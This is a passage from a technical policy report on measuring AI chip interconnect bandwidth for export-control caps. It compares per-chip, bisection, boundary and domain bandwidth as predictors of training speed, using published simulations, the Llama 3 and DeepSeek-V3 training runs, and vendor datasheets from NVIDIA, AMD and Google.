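This puts the chips in a better order. If the H100's ratio is the reference and the first chip in each group counts in full, as under CTP, eight H100s have a counted TPP of about 127,000, eight H800s about 65,000 and eight H20s about 19,000. Adding arithmetic performance never lowers the total, and adding chips always raises it.

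The reference is hard to choose. The formula describes a chip's speed accurately if the chip exchanges data while it computes and the reference matches what the job needs. But the Llama example needs only 0.29 bytes per thousand operations, about a third of the H100's ratio. In a large cluster, the discount would count each H800 as 44 per cent of an H100, but in that example an H800 works at 77 per cent of the H100's speed, even without overlapping communication and computing. An owner could therefore install 2.25 H800s for each H100 allowed under the same cap and train about 1.7 times as fast.

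Better software makes the error larger. The software in *Hiding Communication Cost* kept chips at 64 per cent of their peak rate despite extra traffic between servers. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) also finds that how engineers divide a job can greatly change the balance between computing and communication. A reference of about 0.3 would be safer, because it would count the H800 in full and discount only chips with much slower links. A chip with the H800's arithmetic and 100 GB/s of links would then count as a third of an H100.

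A discount also requires an official to decide which chips belong to the same group. Under the 2006 guide's approach, each server on an InfiniBand network would count separately, so a cluster of thousands of H100s on that network would have the same rating as one server.

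## Which unit best predicts training speed

No bandwidth figure predicts training speed on its own. An H20 has links as fast as an H100's but trains far more slowly, because it does less arithmetic per second. A regulator would also need to know the chips' arithmetic rate and how many there are. Given the arithmetic rate, bandwidth per unit of compute can be calculated from bandwidth per chip, or the reverse, so those two units predict training speed equally well. Which of the other units predicts it best depends on where a training run's traffic goes.

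### Traffic at each chip and across the middle

In a ring all-reduce of S bytes among N chips:

data each chip sends = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × S

data crossing the middle, each way ≈ 2 × S

A ring that passes through each half of the machine once crosses the middle on two links, one in each direction. Each link carries what a single chip sends, so the amount of data crossing the middle hardly depends on the size of the machine.

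In an all-to-all, suppose each chip sends V bytes in total. About half of that goes to chips in the other half of the machine, and N/2 chips are sending in each direction:

data each chip sends = V

data crossing the middle, each way ≈ N × V ÷ 4

If 1,024 chips can each send 50 GB/s, the speed of a 400 Gbit/s network port, an all-reduce of 10 GB takes about 0.4 seconds, because each chip sends about 20 GB. About 20 GB also crosses the middle of the network in each direction, so a bisection bandwidth of 50 GB/s, the same as one chip's bandwidth, would be enough to keep up. These figures would be almost the same with 64 chips.

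If each chip in an all-to-all sends 10 GB, it takes 0.2 seconds to send its data. To keep up, the network must carry 2,560 GB across its middle in each direction in that time, which requires a bisection bandwidth of 12.8 TB/s. This requirement doubles when the number of chips doubles. The table compares the best possible times on three networks.

| Network of 1,024 chips | Per-chip bandwidth (one way) | Bisection bandwidth (one way) | All-reduce of 10 GB | All-to-all, 10 GB per chip |
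|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking tree | 50 GB/s | 25.6 TB/s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Non-blocking tree, slower ports | 25 GB/s | 12.8 TB/s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| 32 by 32 torus | 50 GB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |

The torus divides each chip's 50 GB/s among four links. Hoefler and colleagues explain that an all-reduce can still use all four by running two rings that each visit every chip, share no links and carry data in both directions. The torus therefore finishes the all-reduce in half the time of the tree with slower ports, despite having a sixteenth of its bisection bandwidth. The all-to-all takes eight times as long on the torus as on that tree.

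The first formula gets slightly more complicated when a model is so large that each copy spans many chips. Each chip then holds one part of the gradient and forms a ring with the chips that hold the same part in other copies. Together, these rings send about twice the size of the whole gradient across the middle of the network, however many copies there are.

### Simulated networks with equal bandwidth per chip

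Hoefler and colleagues designed HammingMesh in 2022 to save money by giving up bisection bandwidth that training seldom uses. Each circuit board holds four or sixteen chips, with short, cheap connections between neighbours, and switches join the boards in rows and columns. With four-chip boards, the bisection bandwidth is a quarter of what half the chips can send, and with sixteen-chip boards it is an eighth.

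The HammingMesh paper compares its network with others by timing GPT-3's calculations on A100 chips and simulating the network packet by packet. Each chip could send 200 GB/s in every network. The table gives the paper's step times next to its all-to-all bandwidth figures for clusters of about 1,000 chips.

| Network | All-to-all bandwidth, as a share of what the chips can send | GPT-3 step | GPT-3 step with 16 experts |
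|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking tree | 99.9% | 34.8 ms | 52.2 ms |
| Tree with a quarter of the upper bandwidth | 25.7% | 37.5 ms | 52.9 ms |
| HammingMesh, four-chip boards | 25.4% | 41.7 ms | 58.3 ms |
| HammingMesh, sixteen-chip boards | 11.3% | 49.9 ms | 63.3 ms |
| 2D torus | 2.0% | 72.2 ms | 73.8 ms |

An all-reduce across the whole cluster ran at 98 to 99 per cent of its theoretical best speed on all five networks, as the formulas suggest. All-to-all bandwidth predicted step times poorly. It fell fiftyfold from the first row to the last, but the ordinary GPT-3 step took only about twice as long. The second and third networks had nearly the same all-to-all bandwidth, but GPT-3 took 11 per cent longer on the third.

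Moving from the non-blocking tree to a torus made the ordinary model's step 107 per cent longer, but the step of the model with experts only 41 per cent longer. The formulas would suggest the opposite order, because the model with experts relies on all-to-all exchanges. One likely reason is that the ordinary model's chips worked in groups of four, with frequent all-reduces inside each group. On a torus, only some of a chip's links lead to members of its own group, but on a tree the chip can use its full bandwidth to reach them. The model with experts also spent longer computing, which left more time for its exchanges to overlap with computation. The simulation of the ordinary model contained only one copy of it, so it did not test gradient averaging between copies.

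In another unexpected result, a tree with half the usual upper bandwidth ran an all-to-all exchange at about 51 per cent of full speed in the simulation. Only half of the data in an all-to-all has to cross the middle of the network, so the tree should have run it at full speed. The bottleneck was probably at each lower switch, which serves a few dozen chips. Nearly all the data those chips send is for chips under other switches, and only half of it can leave at once. The boundary bandwidth of the chips under one lower switch would have predicted the result better than the bisection bandwidth did.

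The results for very large machines come from *RailX*, which combines boards of directly linked chips with optical switches. Its largest design has 200,704 chips. Software can set the switches to form either a torus or a network in which each board connects directly to every other board in its row and column. By the paper's formulas, the second network carries about 16 times as much all-to-all traffic as the torus, while a ring all-reduce takes the same time on both. The chips and their links are the same in both networks, so a per-chip limit would not distinguish between them. However, *RailX* simulates single exchanges rather than whole training steps, so its results do not show how much the choice of network affects training speed.

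Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID-LLM*, simulated whole steps for machines of up to 36 chips comparable to H100s. They compared a flat grid, in which each chip links to its neighbours, with a network that links every pair of chips directly and has the same total bandwidth per chip. For a 6 by 6 grid, linking every pair raises the bisection bandwidth roughly fivefold. The direct links made inference up to 3.2 times as fast for Llama 3.1 70B and up to 3.9 times as fast for GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model, but did not speed up training.

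They explain that inference sends many small messages, whose speed depends on how many chips they pass through, while training sends large messages, whose speed depends on bandwidth. Their program also chose the best way to divide each job on each network, so it could avoid layouts that suited the grid badly. Thirty-six chips is very few for training, and the result may not hold when experts are spread over thousands. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that low bisection bandwidth always hurts training more than inference.

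### Removing the top of the network

Bisection bandwidth can also mislead, depending on which links a regulator counts. Many clusters consist of eight-chip servers. The first chip in every server connects to one set of switches, called a rail, the second chip connects to another rail, and so on. Another layer of switches, the spine, joins the eight rails. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving out the spine.

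They first calculated the traffic of several GPT models on up to 3,072 A100s. Tensor parallelism produced over 75 per cent of the traffic, all of it inside servers. More than 99 per cent of pairs of chips exchanged no data. For the largest model, with a trillion parameters, pairs inside a server exchanged about 300 GB per training step, compared with about 6 GB for pairs in different servers. The traffic between servers stayed within a rail, so the spine carried none of it.

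In their model, a network without a spine trains ordinary models as fast as one with a spine and costs 38 to 77 per cent less. Mixture-of-experts models need more connections, because any chip may have to send data to any other. If the destination is on a different rail, the data can go through the fast links inside a server. This lengthens an all-to-all exchange by 8.2 per cent with A100 servers and 11.2 per cent with H100 servers. In their example, with 128 experts on 128 chips, all-to-all exchanges made up 27 per cent of the traffic, so the whole training step would slow by a smaller percentage. They assumed that each expert receives the same number of tokens, which is the easiest case for a network.

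A regulator who examined only the network between the servers would find eight separate pieces. Four rails could go on each side of the cut without severing a link, so the bisection bandwidth would be zero. If the regulator also counted the links inside the servers, the worst cut would run between two groups of servers, and the bisection bandwidth would be the same as before the spine was removed. The owner could report either figure for a machine that trains ordinary models at full speed.

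### Bigger domains or faster links between servers

Wang and colleagues also estimated how the size of a scale-up domain affects training. They assumed that H100s have equally fast links whatever the domain's size, so total domain bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a model with 146 billion parameters, increasing the domain from 8 to 256 chips shortened each step by 30.6 per cent, so training was 1.4 times as fast with 32 times the total domain bandwidth. The trillion-parameter model gained little from domains of more than 32 chips.

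They then kept the domain size fixed and made the links faster, for the trillion-parameter model:

| Change | Shorter steps with 8-chip domains | Shorter steps with 256-chip domains |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the bandwidth inside the domain (300 to 1,200 GB/s per chip) | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Four times the bandwidth between domains (12.5 to 50 GB/s per chip) | 35.9% | 8.0% |

With eight-chip servers, bandwidth between servers mattered much more than bandwidth inside them. With larger domains, bandwidth inside the domain mattered more, because more of the traffic stayed there. The lowest speed inside the domain was already that of an A100, so the table gives little evidence about the effect of a strict cap on those links.

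These results come from an analytical model. Its estimates of chip utilisation came within 2 per cent of published figures for the largest model and within 11 per cent for a smaller one. The study of domain size covers only models without experts. Mixture-of-experts models could benefit more from large domains, because all-to-all exchanges take up so much of each step.

Karfakis and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B on A100 servers that could send either 400 GB/s or 200 GB/s to the rest of the cluster. Up to 2,048 chips, the best way of dividing the job was equally fast on both networks. With 4,096 chips, training took 1.64 times as long on the slower network.

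The batch size stayed the same, so adding chips left each one with less computing per step but did not shrink the gradients. A cap that has no effect on a medium-sized machine can therefore slow a large one considerably. A smaller batch has a similar effect. With eight-chip domains, Wang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model ran at 65 per cent of the ideal speed with 256 sequences per step and 85 per cent with 4,096.

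The A100 comparison also shows a weakness of adding all of a chip's links together. An A100 can send 300 GB/s to chips in its server and, in the faster network, another 50 GB/s to other servers. Halving the bandwidth to other servers lowers the sum by only 7 per cent, from 350 to 325 GB/s. A per-chip figure predicts training speed much better if it lists the two kinds of link separately.

Totals can also hide a single slow link. In a simulation of 96 A100s training Llama 3.1 70B, Karfakis and colleagues cut one link's bandwidth by 75 per cent. The average slowdown in training depended on how they had divided the job and was as high as 34.8 per cent, although the links' total bandwidth would have fallen by less than 1 per cent. Removing the link slowed training by at most 9.1 per cent on average, because the data then took another route.

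### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

The simulations can be checked against two large training runs. Meta reported in 2024 that the network it built for Llama 3 was oversubscribed about 7 to 1 at its top layer. According to Karfakis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 H100s at about 38 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate.

The traffic formulas suggest why Meta could accept so little bandwidth at the top. With 16 million tokens per step, a step takes about 6.3 seconds at that rate. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 810 GB, and about twice that crosses the middle in each direction. If each chip has a 50 GB/s port, 7:1 oversubscription leaves a bisection bandwidth of about 59 TB/s:

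time to cross the middle = 1.62 TB ÷ 59 TB/s ≈ 0.03 seconds

Each copy of the model spans 128 chips, so each chip holds about 6.3 GB of gradients and sends about 12.7 GB:

time to leave each chip = 12.7 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 0.25 seconds

Sending the data across the bisection takes less than half a per cent of the training step, and sending it through the chips' own ports takes about 4 per cent. As in van Berkel's model, a limit on those ports would slow gradient averaging well before a limit on the bisection did. The calculation covers only the basic gradient exchange, but Meta's software also moved other data between servers. There is also no matching run on a non-blocking network to show how much speed Meta gave up.

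DeepSeek-V3 is a harder test because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It was trained on 2,048 H800s, which have slower links than H100s. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek designed the model and its training around those links. An H800 has a nominal bandwidth of 200 GB/s to other chips in its server, of which about 160 GB/s is achievable in practice. Each server also has eight network ports, one per chip. Each port has a nominal bandwidth of 50 GB/s, of which about 40 GB/s is usable for expert traffic.

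DeepSeek dropped tensor parallelism from training because the links inside the servers made it inefficient. It relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and arranged the work so that chips could compute on one group of tokens while exchanging data for another.

DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to eight experts, which it selects from 256, and DeepSeek placed 32 of these on each of eight servers. Without the restriction, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. A server that receives a token passes copies to the right chips over its internal links, so the token crosses the network at most four times instead of eight.

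The saving is large enough to matter. Each transfer and its return take up about 3 bytes for each of roughly 7,000 values. Over 61 layers, with the same traffic in the backward pass:

traffic per token ≤ 3 × 7,000 × 4 servers × 61 layers × 2 ≈ 10 MB

At 40 GB/s, this occupies one port for about 0.26 milliseconds. Each token needs about 250 billion operations, which take 0.25 milliseconds at an H800's peak rate for 16-bit numbers. Communication and computing therefore take about the same time, and the chips can do most of both at once. If tokens went to eight servers, communication would take twice as long as computing at that peak rate.

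DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency was close to Llama 3.1's. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which works out at 37 per cent of the H800's peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The comparison makes the H800 look more efficient than it was, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers. Each chip also had to devote up to 20 of its 132 processing units to communication. Still, cutting the bandwidth of the links inside each server by more than half reduced training speed by far less.

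Network port bandwidth, which Nvidia had not reduced, mattered most for the experts. Bisection bandwidth mattered less, because N in the all-to-all formula is the 64 chips in one expert group, not all 2,048. DeepSeek's network could carry far more traffic between groups than this required, so the run does not show how little bandwidth between groups would have been enough.

### Exchanging updates less often

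DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, weakens the link between bandwidth and speed further. Instead of averaging gradients after every step, each copy of the model trains alone for H steps, and the copies then exchange how far their parameters have moved:

combined update = average over all copies of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

A second optimiser applies this update with momentum, so it also carries over part of earlier updates. This produces a better model than averaging the parameters. The copies send about as much data per exchange as before but exchange H times less often, so average traffic falls by a factor of H.

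Peak bandwidth doesn't fall, because the copies still exchange all the parameters at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The copies can also keep training while a fragment is in transit. If the delay is short, this has little effect on model quality.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes the next version, in which copies no longer have to wait for the slowest one. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready, gives more weight to copies that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result. A copy that breaks down misses some exchanges and catches up later.

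The team trained models on thousands of physical chips and simulated failures on up to 2.4 million. It reports results comparable to ordinary data parallelism for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, on text and images. The loss in quality therefore seems small at the scale tested, but the team used the simulations to study how the method handles failures and did not measure the quality of a model trained on millions of chips. Work on the method continues, and *DistP* (2026) addresses how to choose training settings for larger models without retuning.

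Developers have a reason to adopt this method even if nobody caps their bandwidth, because it lost less time to chip failures in the simulation. The simulation assumed that each chip fails about once a year. With 150,000 chips, a single synchronised machine did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for 16 independent copies. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40 and 86 per cent.

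Exchanging updates less often can greatly reduce the delay caused by a cap on boundary bandwidth. Under the 1 GB/s cap in BIS's 2023 question, the 22-minute gradient exchange takes as long as about 130 ordinary steps. A group that exchanged updates only every 1,300 steps would spend less than a tenth of its time waiting. But the copies of the model would drift further apart between exchanges, so the developer would have to accept some loss of quality or train for longer.

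DiLoCo leaves the traffic inside each copy unchanged, so per-chip bandwidth keeps its value as a predictor better than boundary or bisection bandwidth does.

### Reinforcement learning

Every unit is a weaker predictor of training speed for reinforcement learning, because most of the work is inference. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating the model's attempts at tasks a critical bottleneck. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts without exchanging data, so their output hardly depends on bisection or boundary bandwidth. Total domain bandwidth matters little once a group can hold the model. Per-chip bandwidth has more effect on how quickly each attempt finishes. For DeepSeek-V3 with its experts on separate chips, Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second over 50 GB/s ports and about 1,200 over 900 GB/s links. But a developer with slow links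 can run more attempts at once, so total output need not fall nearly as much. Bandwidth per unit of compute has the same limitation. A cap low enough to slow the generation of attempts would also slow commercial inference.

### Ranking by workload

The table ranks the units by how well they predict training speed when the regulator knows the number of chips and their arithmetic rate. In the table, per-chip bandwidth means the bandwidth of the links that carry the traffic in question, and it also represents bandwidth per unit of compute.

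| Workload | Best | Second | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism inside a domain | Per-chip bandwidth | Total domain bandwidth | Boundary bandwidth |
| Gradient averaging after every step | Boundary bandwidth of each server or rack | Per-chip bandwidth | Bisection bandwidth |
| Expert exchange among a few servers | Boundary bandwidth of each server | Per-chip bandwidth | Bisection bandwidth |
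| Expert exchange across the whole machine | Bisection bandwidth | Boundary bandwidth of small groups | Total domain bandwidth |
| Training with rare exchanges (DiLoCo) | Per-chip bandwidth | Total domain bandwidth | Bisection bandwidth |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | Per-chip bandwidth, but weakly | Total domain bandwidth | Bisection bandwidth |

In a network with only one kind of link, such as a torus, per-chip bandwidth is the best predictor for gradient averaging because there is no slower tier between servers. The evidence for ranking bisection bandwidth first comes from traffic formulas and simulations of single exchanges, and DeepSeek avoided that kind of traffic by keeping each token's experts on a few servers. Large training runs usually combine the first three workloads, and per-chip bandwidth is the best single predictor for these runs, provided that links inside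 a server and ports between servers are counted separately.

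## Whether vendors report comparable figures

NVIDIA lists a link bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s for a two-chip Blackwell module in its GB200 rack. Until September 2026 it published the same figure for a single chip of the next generation, Rubin, and press reports also give it for a single chip in AMD's competing Helios rack. Each Blackwell chip has half that bandwidth, but the three products look equal if only the listed figures are compared. An official applying a cap in TB/s would face this problem with almost every pair of datasheets.

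### What the vendors publish

The table lists six systems from three vendors. The NVIDIA figures come from its product pages, including the page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA is now shipping. Google Cloud documents two of Google's processors in *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The per-chip figure for Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Google's own technical description, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), states only that the bandwidth doubled.

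The AMD figures come from two press reports, Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* and TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. A dash marks a value missing from these sources. The table does not cover the large AI systems that Amazon and Huawei build.

| System | Status | Chips per domain | Link bandwidth per chip | Total | Topology | Bisection |
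|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | shipped | 72 | 1.8 TB/s, both directions | 130 TB/s | switches | – |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | shipping | 72 | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s | switches | – |
| AMD Helios | launched July 2026 | 72 (260 ÷ 3.6) | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s | – | – |
| Google TPU v6e | available | 256 | 800 GB/s, both directions | 102.4 TB/s, as "all-reduce bandwidth" | 2D torus | 3.2 TB/s |
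| Google Ironwood | available since November 2025 | 9,216 | 1,200 GB/s, both directions | – | 3D torus | – |
| Google TPU 8t | announced April 2026 | 9,600 | 19.2 Tbit/s | – | 3D torus | – |

Every row has a per-chip figure, but only the TPU v6e has a bisection figure. NVIDIA and AMD advertise the total bandwidth of a rack, which customers buy as a finished product. Google rents out parts of its pods (its name for scale-up domains), so the topology and per-chip bandwidth are more useful to its customers.

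### One rack, three figures

The GB200 NVL72 shows that correct figures for the same machine can differ widely. According to AMAX (2024), a server builder, each of the 72 chips has 18 ports of 100 GB/s, and nine switch trays have 144 ports each. That makes 1,296 ports on each side, so every chip port has its own switch port. This fits Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture*, which calls the newer Rubin rack's 72-chip network non-blocking.

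An article by NVIDIA states that the 1.8 TB/s per chip counts both directions, a detail that the product page omits. The conversion then runs as follows:

per chip, both directions = 18 × 100 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s

total, both directions = 72 × 1.8 TB/s = 129.6 TB/s, advertised as 130 TB/s

total, one way = 129.6 TB/s ÷ 2 = 64.8 TB/s

bisection, one way = 36 × 0.9 TB/s = 32.4 TB/s

A law that capped "the bandwidth of a domain" at 100 TB/s would ban this rack if the official used the first total, but allow it under either of the other two figures. Even "64.8 TB/s" is ambiguous, because it is both the rack's one-way total and its bisection bandwidth counted in both directions.

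An official can add up the ports on either the chips or the switches and get the same total. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 28.8 TB/s for each of the nine switch trays in a Rubin rack, which add up to 259 TB/s, the total NVIDIA originally advertised. Adding both the chip and switch ports would count every link twice.

Some published figures are wrong. The AI-generated summary above NVIDIA's article gives the total bandwidth of the 72 chips as "over 1 PB/s" (1,000 TB/s), about eight times the correct figure. That number would fit a domain of 576 chips.

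### Converting the other systems

The next table converts each system to one-way terabytes per second. It assumes that the two NVIDIA racks have non-blocking networks and that AMD counts both directions for Helios. TechRadar treated the two companies' racks as equal when both had 260 TB/s, which makes sense only if both companies count bandwidth the same way.

| System | Per chip, one way | Total, one way | Bisection, one way |
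|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 TB/s | 72 × 0.9 = 64.8 TB/s | 36 × 0.9 = 32.4 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 TB/s | 72 × 1.5 = 108 TB/s | 36 × 1.5 = 54 TB/s |
| Helios | 3.6 ÷ 2 = 1.8 TB/s | 72 × 1.8 = 129.6 TB/s | at most 36 × 1.8 = 64.8 TB/s |
| TPU v6e | 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 TB/s | 256 × 0.4 = 102.4 TB/s | 32 links × 0.1 = 3.2 TB/s |
| Ironwood | 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 TB/s | 9,216 × 0.6 = 5,530 TB/s | 12.8 or 76.8 TB/s, for example |
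| TPU 8t | 19.2 ÷ 8 ÷ 2 = 1.2 TB/s | 9,600 × 1.2 = 11,520 TB/s | 25.6 or 160 TB/s, for example |

Google publishes enough to recalculate every value in the TPU v6e row. In a torus of 16 by 16 chips, 32 links cross the narrowest cut between its two halves, and each carries 100 GB/s one way, which gives exactly Google's 3.2 TB/s. Google's bisection figure therefore counts one direction, while its per-chip figure counts both. The "all-reduce bandwidth" of 102.4 TB/s is also a one-way total. A reader who assumed that the whole table counted both directions would wrongly halve the bisection bandwidth to get a one-way figure.

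For the two larger Google pods, the bisection depends on the pod's shape, which the documentation doesn't give. Ironwood's 9,216 chips could form a torus of 16 by 24 by 24, which can be halved by cutting as few as 768 links, or one of 8 by 8 by 144, which can be halved by cutting 128. For the TPU 8t, the table uses shapes of 20 by 20 by 24 and 8 by 8 by 150. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the pod's optical switches can create slices of any size or shape, so even Google could give only a range for the whole pod.

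### Directions, bits and bytes

Confusing bits with bytes changes a figure eightfold, and this mistake is common in reports on Google's chips. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) quotes a Google announcement that gives Ironwood's link rate as 9.6 Tbit/s, or 1,200 GB/s, in line with the documentation. But an earlier launch text that BigDATAwire credits to Google has "1.2 Tbps bidirectional", which would be 150 GB/s.

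Reports also mistake bits for bytes. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) gives a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second for the network that joins 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives the figure as 47 petabytes per second (PB/s), which is eight times too high.

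Even the correct unit leaves the direction of the 47 petabits unclear. ITPro puts each chip's port on this network at 400 Gbit/s, so half the chips could send at most:

67,000 × 400 Gbit/s = 26.8 petabits per second

The published figure is well above this limit. It probably counts both directions, which would make the one-way figure 23.5 petabits per second, or about 2,900 TB/s. If so, Google uses one convention for the bisection of a small pod and another for its largest network.

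Port speeds quoted in bits normally count one direction, while chip vendors tend to quote their fastest links in bytes and count both directions. The two conventions often appear in the same table. Google lists 1,200 GB/s of link bandwidth for Ironwood next to 100 Gbit/s of data-centre network bandwidth, so the links look 12 times as fast as the network if the units are ignored. In one-way bytes, the figures are 600 GB/s and 12.5 GB/s, which makes the links 48 times as fast.

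Google's description of the topology contains another inconsistency. It gives Ironwood "bi-directional bandwidth of 200 GBps per axis", but three axes at that rate add up to 600 GB/s, half the documented total. The number makes sense for a single link counted in both directions, because each chip has two links on every axis.

Vendors' figures also give a link's bandwidth under ideal conditions. The usable rate is lower because some capacity goes to addressing and error correction, and software rarely keeps a link full. The loss was a fifth on DeepSeek's H800s, so a vendor that reported usable bandwidth could look that much slower than a competitor that reported the ideal figure for identical links.

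### Which links count

For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists 216 TB/s for the fast links, 65 TB/s for the links between host processors and AI chips, and 32.4 TB/s for the network. A footnote marks only the network figure as bidirectional, although the fast-link figure clearly counts both directions too. If the host figure does as well, a manufacturer that added all three would report 313 TB/s, 45 per cent more than one that counted only the fast links.

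Even the network figure depends on which cards it includes. An NVIDIA article lists 1.6 Tbit/s of network bandwidth per Rubin chip, which is 0.4 TB/s counting both directions, while the product page lists 0.45 TB/s. TechRadar noticed the 12.5 per cent increase and found no explanation from the company. The higher figure may also count a second kind of network card, which handles storage and management traffic. Each tray has one of these cards, with 800 Gbit/s for its four chips, so each chip's share is 0.05 TB/s counting both directions, which equals the difference between the two figures.

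The network figures are the basis for a limit on boundary bandwidth, so they need converting too:

| System | Published figure | Per chip, one way | Domain boundary, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 400 Gbit/s per chip | 50 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 0.45 TB/s per chip, both directions | 225 GB/s | 16.2 TB/s |
| TPU v6e | 25.6 Tbit/s per pod | 12.5 GB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ironwood | 100 Gbit/s per chip | 12.5 GB/s | 115 TB/s |
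| TPU 8t | 400 Gbit/s per chip | 50 GB/s | 480 TB/s |

The figure for the GB200's network card comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, which, unusually, gives the bandwidth of the chip's fast links in one direction, as 900 GB/s. The table treats all figures in bits as one-way.

Leaving out the network cards hardly affects the per-chip figure for the TPU 8t, since they add only 50 GB/s, or 4 per cent, to 1,200 GB/s, but it affects the bisection bandwidth much more. In the more compact torus, the fast links carry 160 TB/s between the two halves of a pod. Half the pod's chips could send another 240 TB/s through their network ports if the outer network is non-blocking, as Google describes it. The pod's bisection bandwidth is therefore 160 TB/s if the definition covers only the fast links, or 400 TB/s if it covers both networks.

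### Dies, packages and spare chips

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin page lists 72 AI processors in a rack, but a row labelled "Total NVIDIA + HBM4 Chips" gives 1,296 because that total includes every individual piece of silicon, including memory. By that count, a single Rubin processor is 12 chips. NVIDIA had also planned to name the rack after its number of processor dies but went back to counting packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026).

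The same question arises with Google's Ironwood, because programs treat the two processor dies, or chiplets, in each package as separate devices. A full pod therefore looks like 18,432 devices. The connection between the two chiplets is six times as fast as one of the links to other packages, or about 1,200 GB/s counting both directions, which equals the bandwidth of all the package's external links together. If a rule counted each chiplet as a chip and included this connection, each chiplet would have 1,800 GB/s (1,200 plus half of the package's external bandwidth), and the pod's total bandwidth would triple.

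Spare chips cause a smaller difference. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google's inference system, the TPU 8i, connects up to 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Counting the spares raises the total by 12.5 per cent.

Vendors can also add up the bandwidth of chips that do not form a single domain. In *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD*, NVIDIA advertises "10 PB/s total scale-up bandwidth" for an installation of 40 racks, although chips in different racks don't share a single fast network. The installation's 1,152 Rubin chips account for about 4.1 PB/s at the per-chip rate NVIDIA gave at the time, so most of the total must come from other racks, such as those with Groq inference chips.

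### Figures that change after publication

In September 2026, NVIDIA lowered the published bandwidth of a Rubin chip from 3.6 to 3 TB/s and the rack's total from 260 to 216 TB/s. TechRadar reports that the company edited its product pages without an announcement, and uses copies of those pages to date the change to between 1 and 11 September. Hardwareluxx attributes the lower speed to difficulty keeping the electrical signals clean at the original frequency.

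The old figures are still in circulation. An earlier NVIDIA datasheet lists 260 TB/s, and TechRadar found that the page for a smaller server with eight Rubin chips gave 3.6 TB/s per chip but a total of 24 TB/s, which works out to 3 TB/s per chip.

A cap of 3.2 TB/s per chip, counting both directions, would have made the Rubin illegal until NVIDIA changed the bandwidth listed on a web page. Under the 2022 US rule, an out-of-date brochure might have kept the chip above the limit. The laboratory test in the 2026 rule handles such discrepancies better.

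### Which units survive conversion

Bandwidth per chip is the easiest of the four units to compare across vendors. For all six systems, an official can get a one-way figure by dividing the two-way total by two, after first dividing by eight if the vendor reports bits rather than bytes. The main risk is that a figure isn't labeled as one-way or two-way. An official can often settle this by multiplying the number of links by the rate of each, but if the vendor has published neither the direction nor the links, as with the AMD figures in the press, the official has to ask.

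Total domain bandwidth is also easy to convert if the vendor states which chips the total includes. Google doesn't advertise a total for Ironwood, but anyone can calculate it from the chip count and the bandwidth per chip. Boundary bandwidth is harder to convert because a rack's network cards are often optional and a buyer can replace them. The vendor's figure describes a standard configuration, which may differ from the one the buyer has installed.

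Bandwidth per unit of compute has every problem of the per-chip figure, plus those of the arithmetic rate. NVIDIA's pages list 16-bit rates of 360 PFLOP/s for the GB200 rack and 288 PFLOP/s for the Rubin rack, but only the GB200 figure relies on the shortcut for matrices with many zeros. Dividing each chip's bandwidth by its dense rate gives 0.72 bytes per thousand operations for GB200 and 0.75 for Rubin, so the ratio has hardly changed. Using the published rates instead gives 0.36 and 0.75, which makes the ratio appear to double.

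Bisection bandwidth can be worked out from vendor information only when the vendor publishes the wiring of a fixed network, and then only for the product itself. If a buyer joins 100 racks, NVIDIA's datasheet can't give the cluster's bisection bandwidth, because the buyer chooses the switches that connect the racks. A rule based on bisection bandwidth would have to require the cluster's owner to report it.

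### Wording for a rule

A definition can settle most of these questions in a few sentences. A drafter could start with this wording:

1. The interconnect bandwidth of a chip is the highest total rate at which it can send data out of its package, in gigabytes per second. One gigabyte is a billion bytes of eight bits. If a link sends and receives at different rates, the higher rate counts.
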